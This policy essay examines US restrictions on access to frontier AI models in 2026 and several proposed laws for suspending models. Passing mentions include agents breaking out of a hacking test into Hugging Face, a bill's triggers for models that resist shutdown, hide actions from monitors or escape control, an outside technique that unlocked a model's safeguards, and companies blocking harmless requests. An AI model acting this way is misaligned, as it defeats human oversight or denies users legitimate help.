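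For most work, the evidence at the end of 2026 does not support the fear of a lasting concentration of power, since the public can buy nearly the same help that JPMorganChase gets. The argument is much stronger in cybersecurity and biology, where a small firm that fails the vetting must use a weaker tool while the filters remain. The Stimson essay also predicts that restrictions will push other countries toward Chinese models. That shift began before the June order, and few figures separate the order's effect from the appeal of low prices.

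Secret lists add the risk of favoritism. Hurel points out that "trusted partner" does not describe any particular level of access, so people can read it as a political label used in place of a technical one. Companies on the list can also use the label to win contracts. She notes that Trump and other officials have favored taking government stakes in AI companies, after the government acquired 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. If the government owned part of one developer while approving early customers for all of them, it would profit from its own decisions.

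A government has good reason to keep some names private, because attackers could use a list of Mythos users to choose whom to steal access from. Outsiders did get into the model on the day Anthropic announced it. But a government can publish its criteria without the names. It could also report how many organizations applied and how many it turned down.

No organization has publicly shown that it lost access for political reasons. The government limited OpenAI as well as Anthropic, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic while the company was still fighting the Pentagon in court. These facts are evidence against simple political favoritism, but a small firm that officials dropped from a proposed list might never find out. Even if it suspected unfair treatment, it could not prove it without published criteria.

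The strongest reply to these complaints is that the chosen partners defend systems everyone uses, including people abroad who never use Mythos. Solomon made a similar argument in April, when Canada was still outside the program. The argument is weaker for software that only one country or company uses, such as a records system that a Danish region built for itself, which nobody at Microsoft will scan. Canada, Japan and the EU had all benefited from the partners' patches, but they still wanted their own access.

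### Will most countries lose the best models?

Leicht made the gloomiest forecast, that access to frontier AI would soon be scarce for nearly everyone outside a small American circle. He expected developers to restrict their strongest models to prevent misuse and to stop rivals from copying them through distillation. The US government would then turn those limits into a general rule.

His less familiar argument is economic. A software company can sell another copy at almost no cost, so it wants every foreign customer it can get. An AI company needs scarce chips to answer each request, so serving a bank in Lisbon may leave less capacity for one in Ohio. A country with a large market therefore has less bargaining power over AI companies than it had over ordinary software companies. He thinks better chips and methods don't solve this because they make last year's abilities cheap while the newest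 ones grow more expensive.

He also expected Washington to use access as a bargaining chip, as the Trump administration has done with intelligence in trade talks. Most people would then get new models months late and only through limited products such as chatbots.

The June order showed he was right that foreigners could lose access to a frontier model overnight, but other parts of the forecast have not come true so far. Foreigners and Americans regained access to Fable 5 at the same time, and developers abroad can still build on the newest public models. Officials worried in April that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers, but the company denied it, and GPT-6.2 Astra did professional tasks at less than a third of its predecessor's cost. Bessent's promise to Japan shows that officials were willing to offer access as a diplomatic favor, but there is no public case of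 them threatening to withdraw it to win a trade dispute.

Leicht wants allies to get some leverage. A country could offer American companies cheap energy for data centers in return for a contract that guarantees access to frontier models, and cut off the power if the companies broke it. With expensive buildings at stake, the companies would have good reason to lobby against any order from Washington to break the contract. The plan might have made officials hesitate in June, but Anthropic would still have had to obey Lutnick's letter that evening. According to Hurel, Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. Anthropic chose to negotiate instead, which HSF Kramer thinks may have got results faster than a lawsuit would have.

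Other governments want models of their own. A group that includes the defense companies BAE Systems and Babcock has announced plans for Britain's first "fully sovereign" frontier model, and the European Commission has proposed a package to build up European AI and computing. Singapore's national program builds on the Chinese company Alibaba's downloadable Qwen models. Hurel doubts that such projects will bring full independence. Some began before the June order, so they reflect an older worry about dependence that the order made worse.

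Defenders of the limits can point out that the public has faced only short delays. It lost Fable 5 for 19 days and waited 13 days for GPT-5.6. Foreign institutions have waited longer. AISI went about six weeks without permission to test Mythos 5.1, and ENISA waited three months for Mythos 5, which is longer than some models stay at the frontier.

They can also point to misuse of models that are open to everyone. Japan Today's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* summarizes a report on misuse of Claude that Anthropic published in September. The cases include state-sponsored surveillance, propaganda and spyware in Mali. In late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a publicly available model to automate most of an attack on about 30 targets. A model with stronger hacking skills and no filters would presumably have helped such people more, so vetting customers for Mythos makes sense.

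That doesn't mean allied agencies should wait too. Officials said they held models back from Britain for a separate reason, to secure American systems first. That could justify a delay of a few weeks while agencies install patches, but officials never published a time limit, and AISI regained access only after a minister lobbied for it.

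## Proposals to set the limit by law

No statute specifies when US officials may keep an AI model from the public. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law against Anthropic in June 2026, and the White House simply asked OpenAI to wait. On July 23, three weeks after Claude Fable 5 returned, House members introduced two bills that would create an explicit power to stop a model.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after a model has escaped control or done serious harm.

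Anthropic drafted a bill too, and Politico published it on October 16. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would leave the decision to a federal judge. Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a stricter plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

Researchers outside the companies and Congress have their own proposals. The Atlantic Council wants three reforms to prevent a repeat of the events of June. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, sets conditions for a temporary power in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The paper *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes sorting all AI systems into three tiers with different access rules.

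| Proposal | What triggers a limit | Who decides | What they must show | How long it lasts | How to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Commerce secretary | A preliminary judgment, later a written finding | Up to 45 days, then 90 at a time | Hearing at the department, then federal court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A model resists shutdown, hides its actions, escapes control or does unintended harm | Homeland security secretary | That the incident happened | No limit | Petition within 48 hours, appeals court within 60 days |
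| Anthropic's draft | Same scale of harm, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent danger that no alternative would prevent | No limit reported | Higher court |
| Amodei's plan | Unacceptable risk, or abilities that outrun safeguards | Government, with its own or licensed testers | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | An administrative process, not yet defined |
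| Atlantic Council | Published criteria | CAISI finds the danger, the Bureau of Industry and Security acts | Written finding of broad, ongoing harm | 30 days, renewable on new evidence | Process set out in the criteria |
| Center for American Progress | A risk to national security | Executive branch | Reasons that it must disclose | Temporary | Courts, perhaps Congress |
| MAIAM | High rating for capability, autonomy, field of use or purpose | Independent evaluation body | Test results and the developer's declared purpose | While the system stays in the top tier | Supplying more evidence of safety |

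### What counts as an emergency

The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The danger must come from a single incident in which the model gives people help they cannot get elsewhere with a weapon, carries out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The secretary can act without waiting for a technical assessment, and can skip the usual warning if the danger is too close to give one.

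The order must describe the danger "with reasonable particularity" and state what would end the restriction, including any repair that would be enough. Congress would receive every order within three days, and the secretary would have to publish the final ones.

An order could cover only some users, purposes or means of access, so the secretary could block help with hacking and leave the model on sale for other uses. The order would also cover later models trained largely on the restricted model's answers, unless it provided otherwise. That clause is aimed at distillation, but a company in Beijing could ignore it.

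The Kill Switch Act targets a model's own misconduct. The secretary can act if a model hides its actions from a monitoring system, even if nobody has been hurt. But the bill's list of incidents does not clearly cover a model that follows a criminal's instructions to help break into a hospital, because the model has not disobeyed anyone. The secretary's response must be proportionate, and the company must tell users, as far as practicable, how the order affects them.

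The bill excludes incidents during structured testing. Lawyers could dispute whether that would exclude the break-in at Hugging Face, since OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they left it.

The two bills would also conflict if Congress passed both as written. The FRONTIER Act would be the only authority under which any federal official, including the president, could limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so Homeland Security might be unable to act on the incidents that looked most dangerous.

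### From Anthropic's draft to Amodei's plan

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could not suspend a model on its own. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the department, which would then have to ask a judge in Washington for a suspension. AI companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

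Critics quickly objected to the draft. In thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the judge would have to consider the harm a suspension did to the developer but was not required to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He was surprised that the government would not license the evaluators, because they could end up competing to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

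Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, promised revisions on October 18. Dario Amodei's plan of November 30 changed the approach considerably. Under it, government agencies or testers they license would carry out mandatory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek summary. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, lists a power to block both public release and a company's internal use through "a defined administrative process", which the plan does not yet specify.

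Amodei also wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build its successors. This would not necessarily delay public access, because the company could in principle sell the model during the wait. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself.

### Temporary powers and permanent tiers

The Atlantic Council and the Center for American Progress both accept that officials may sometimes need to stop a model, but they are mainly concerned with what happens afterwards. The Center would apply its conditions to all models, including open-weight ones, whatever legal authority officials used. That matters because a request to a company can limit public access as effectively as an order. The FRONTIER Act would let a company sue over an unauthorized restriction, but OpenAI would probably not have sued over a 13-day delay that it had agreed to.

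MAIAM would create a standing limit that doesn't depend on an emergency. Anyone could use the lowest tier of access, meant for learning, without giving a name. Researchers and businesses could use the middle tier after registering and passing identity checks, which would tighten as the systems get stronger. Only vetted organizations could use the top tier, where every use would leave a record and nobody could download the weights.

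The paper rates each system on four scales and places it in the highest tier it reaches on any of them. The top level of the autonomy scale covers systems that can create helper agents or acquire resources by themselves. Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents while building an operating system. On a strict reading it belongs in the top tier, so ordinary subscribers would lose access to it and to most of the other strong models now on sale. Many would probably switch to GLM-5.3 or another downloadable model.

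The paper accepts such drawbacks because a developer can withdraw a model only if it is hosted. This is a reason to keep the strongest weights private, but a much weaker reason to keep a novelist or an accountant from using a hosted model with filters.

### Choosing who decides

Unlike anyone else in this debate, the NSA can see which foreign hackers are active and what they are trying to break into, so it may recognize a danger that a public test would miss. It answers to the president and to congressional committees that do much of their work in secret. The public would blame it for an attack it failed to foresee, but hardly for making a shop owner wait a month for a better model, so it will tend to withhold too much. The current executive order also has it test models only for hacking ability.

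The Atlantic Council prefers CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, because a standards body can publish its methods and other laboratories can repeat the tests. CAISI is likely to miss dangers for which nobody has written a good test. It is also short of money and has no confirmed director. Its place in a standards agency does not guarantee openness, since officials told it in June to stop publishing its findings. The Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if that information can get their products pulled, so the rules on which models it reviews should not depend on what companies volunteer.

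A judge is the most independent of the candidates and has to explain the decision, which a higher court can correct. But the judge learns about the model mainly from the two sides, and in an emergency the developer's engineers will know far more than the government's lawyers. If the government carries the burden of proof, a dangerous model may stay on sale while officials gather evidence. If the law tells judges to defer to officials on national security, the hearing may change little.

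Members of Congress answer to voters more directly than the other possible decision-makers do, but they can't settle a dispute about one model at short notice. They can write the rule in advance, though they usually write it too late and base it on a number that becomes outdated. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the 10^26 training-compute threshold but not lower it, even as training grows more efficient.

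The companies know their own models best, but they answer to investors and customers, and competition pushes them toward release. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after writing that, as far as it knew, nobody's safeguards were strong enough yet. But OpenAI delayed Astra by several weeks, and both companies have blocked many harmless requests, so they sometimes err toward restriction too.

The FRONTIER Act gives the decision to a cabinet secretary, who can act within hours and whom Congress can question afterwards. The president can fire the secretary, so the secretary will probably lean the way the president does. The Atlantic Council's division of work is a better protection. It would require one office to make a written finding of danger before another could act, so an official who wanted a model removed would have to convince someone else with test results. The FRONTIER Act requires the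 secretary only to consult the new under secretary for AI security, whom the secretary can overrule.

### June 12 under two of the proposals

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft set nearly the same threshold of danger, but one lets officials act before a judge rules, while the other requires them to persuade a judge first.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick would have started that Friday with Amazon's report and the worried calls from other companies. He would have needed only a preliminary judgment that Fable 5 presented an imminent catastrophic risk. He would probably have made that judgment, because officials already regarded any model at Mythos's level as a threat to national security. Anthropic would have been entitled to a warning and a chance to repair the flaw, unless he explained in writing why there was no time. He could then have suspended the model for everyone, without a rule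 about nationality.

The order would have lapsed by July 27, and no court could have reviewed it before then unless Lutnick issued a final order or Anthropic challenged the law as unconstitutional. Anthropic could have requested a hearing at the department, where Lutnick would have had to hand over the information he relied on and show that adequate evidence supported the order.

The hearing might have depended on whether officials must compare a model with its competitors, which the bill does not clearly settle. Anthropic's best argument was that GPT-5.5 and weaker models could do the same thing. The bill favors Anthropic here because it covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help "is not publicly available". But its separate exception for public information counts only sources "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model), so Lutnick's lawyers could have argued that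 dangerous help does not become public when a rival chatbot offers it.

A final order seems unlikely, because by the end of June the government's testers considered the improved safeguards extraordinarily strong. Fable 5 would probably have returned around July 1, as it did, or somewhat earlier, since Anthropic would have learned from the order on the first day what it had to fix.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to convince a judge that a catastrophe was imminent and that no alternative would prevent it. Its evidence was one report, less than a day old, about flaws that other models could also find. Anthropic could have offered a new filter as the alternative. The judge would most likely have refused the department's request, and the public would have kept the model while the company worked on the filter. If Amazon's technique had unlocked everything Mythos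 could do, attackers could have used those capabilities during that time.

Politico reported that the draft bill would bar every other federal department and officer from suspending a model. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino as saying that the bill "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls". If he is right, Lutnick could have sent the same letter under the new law.

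The Kill Switch Act would not have applied to Fable 5, because Amazon's researchers were testing the model and it followed their instructions. The Atlantic Council's standard of "broad, ongoing harm" would also have kept the model online if officials had taken it literally, since nobody had reported an attack. The Council thinks officials might still have restricted the model.

None of the proposed time limits would have shortened the shutdown, because it lasted 19 days and the shortest proposed limit was 30. They would have mattered only if the talks had gone on longer. The requirement to give reasons would have made a bigger difference in June.

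### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, has accused Anthropic since 2025 of seeking regulatory capture, meaning industry control of the rules meant to restrain it. In August 2026 he called federal testing before release a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driver's licenses. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that models would wait in a queue and that China would win. In September he told Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman that they could slow down whenever they liked, because their companies were the frontier. According to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that the threat of lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack already gave them good reason to be careful.

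The economic argument is that an audit is largely a fixed cost, so a startup may be unable to afford one that a company with millions of customers would barely notice. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major airline. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that such rules could burden open-source models, which may become Anthropic's most serious competitors. It also notes that METR, an evaluator Amodei has praised, receives money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

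Defenders of the FRONTIER Act answer that it would not require approval before a model is released. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that the bill licenses the evaluators instead. Continuous outside assessment would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Smaller developers of frontier models would mainly have to publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Evaluators would have to show that they were independent of the industry.

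A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal fits the comparison with the airline board much better. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models for Energy Department testing before selling them.

Still, part of the objection holds against the FRONTIER Act. Its emergency orders could reach any developer of a frontier model, whatever its revenue, and 45 days offline might ruin a company with one product. Licensed evaluators would also be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which weakens the remedy Sacks prefers. InfoCom reports that Amodei's plan keeps developers liable even when they follow the rules. Liability is a useful addition to safety rules but a poor substitute, because victims can sue only after the harm, and no company could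 pay for the damage from an epidemic.

### Approval and the control of speech

A government that approves models could start judging them by what they say. In *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (2026), Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes how this happened in China. In 2022 the government began making internet platforms register their algorithms, and in 2023 it required security assessments for public AI services. Over time, regulators also began requiring models to fit "core socialist values" before approving them. Loesel fears that an American approval condition about cyber weapons could likewise become a demand that a model explain why it disagrees with federal policy.

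The Center for American Progress, on the other side of politics, has a similar fear. It points to Trump's order against "woke AI" and imagines officials secretly demanding changes to a model's answers before allowing its release. It also imagines them giving one party's national committee a new model before an election and making the other wait. Both cases are hypothetical, and nobody has shown that officials made such a demand in 2026.

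Loesel proposes keeping testing voluntary and leaving it to CAISI. He wrote in May, a month before officials used export controls against a company that already had a testing agreement with CAISI. Officials with other powers keep their leverage even when testing is voluntary. A law with a short list of permitted reasons for limiting access might restrain them more, since a model's political opinions would not be on the list.

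If a company needs permission to sell a model, an official can punish it by doing nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model would stay on sale unless the secretary acted and stated why. The secretary would still have some leverage, because he or she would not have to publish provisional orders, and a company that feared one might quietly give in. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring the secretary to publish every order, with technical details removed, soon after it took effect.

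### Too weak to stop a dangerous release

Other critics think these bills protect the companies too well. thezvi argues that officials must be able to take a model down first and argue about it later, because some mistakes with frontier AI are irreversible. He notes that the government already did this with Fable 5, but without rules. He is also troubled by the high thresholds, since the Hugging Face break-in caused neither $1 billion in damage nor 50 deaths. Cimino replied that Anthropic had taken its threshold from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it.

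Bullock gave the best argument for a weaker emergency shutdown power, which is that officials could easily abuse a strong one against a company the president disliked. Even someone who takes the risks seriously might want to limit it for that reason. Anthropic's year with the Pentagon makes this a practical concern. The FRONTIER Act addresses it by letting the secretary act quickly and then requiring evidence within weeks. This seems a better compromise than making the government prove its case while the model is still available.

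Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and ban "superintelligent" AI permanently. Casar responded to Amodei's plan by saying that blog posts are nice but laws are better, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the strongest AI first.

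The bills would also do little about open-weight models. The FRONTIER Act's definition of deployment covers giving others a model to copy, so the secretary could stop an American company from publishing weights, but not a Chinese company.

The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for frontier AI, including laws in California and New York. The bill grew out of a wider package, the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock judged that package the best federal framework yet proposed, but worse than nothing as written because it would override so many state laws. Amodei's plan would instead make federal rules a minimum that states could exceed.

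### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Congress has passed neither this bill nor the Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless it acts first. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI legislation could not be rushed. The House then left for the election campaign.

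Anthropic's draft never became a formal bill. The company had not produced a final version by late October, according to iXBT's Russian report *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). The report also describes Sacks's complaint that the draft would hurt startups. Amodei's plan is still an outline. The administration could have adopted the Atlantic Council's first reform without Congress by publishing criteria in its August framework, but it kept the framework private.

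The next Congress may be more willing to act. Democrats will control both chambers from January (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), with 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). If they all voted for a bill, it would still need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. Trump has dismissed calls for strict AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

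Wiblin thinks kill switches and mandatory incident reports might attract majorities that large, though he is less sure of them than of tighter export controls on China. Supporters could also attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass.
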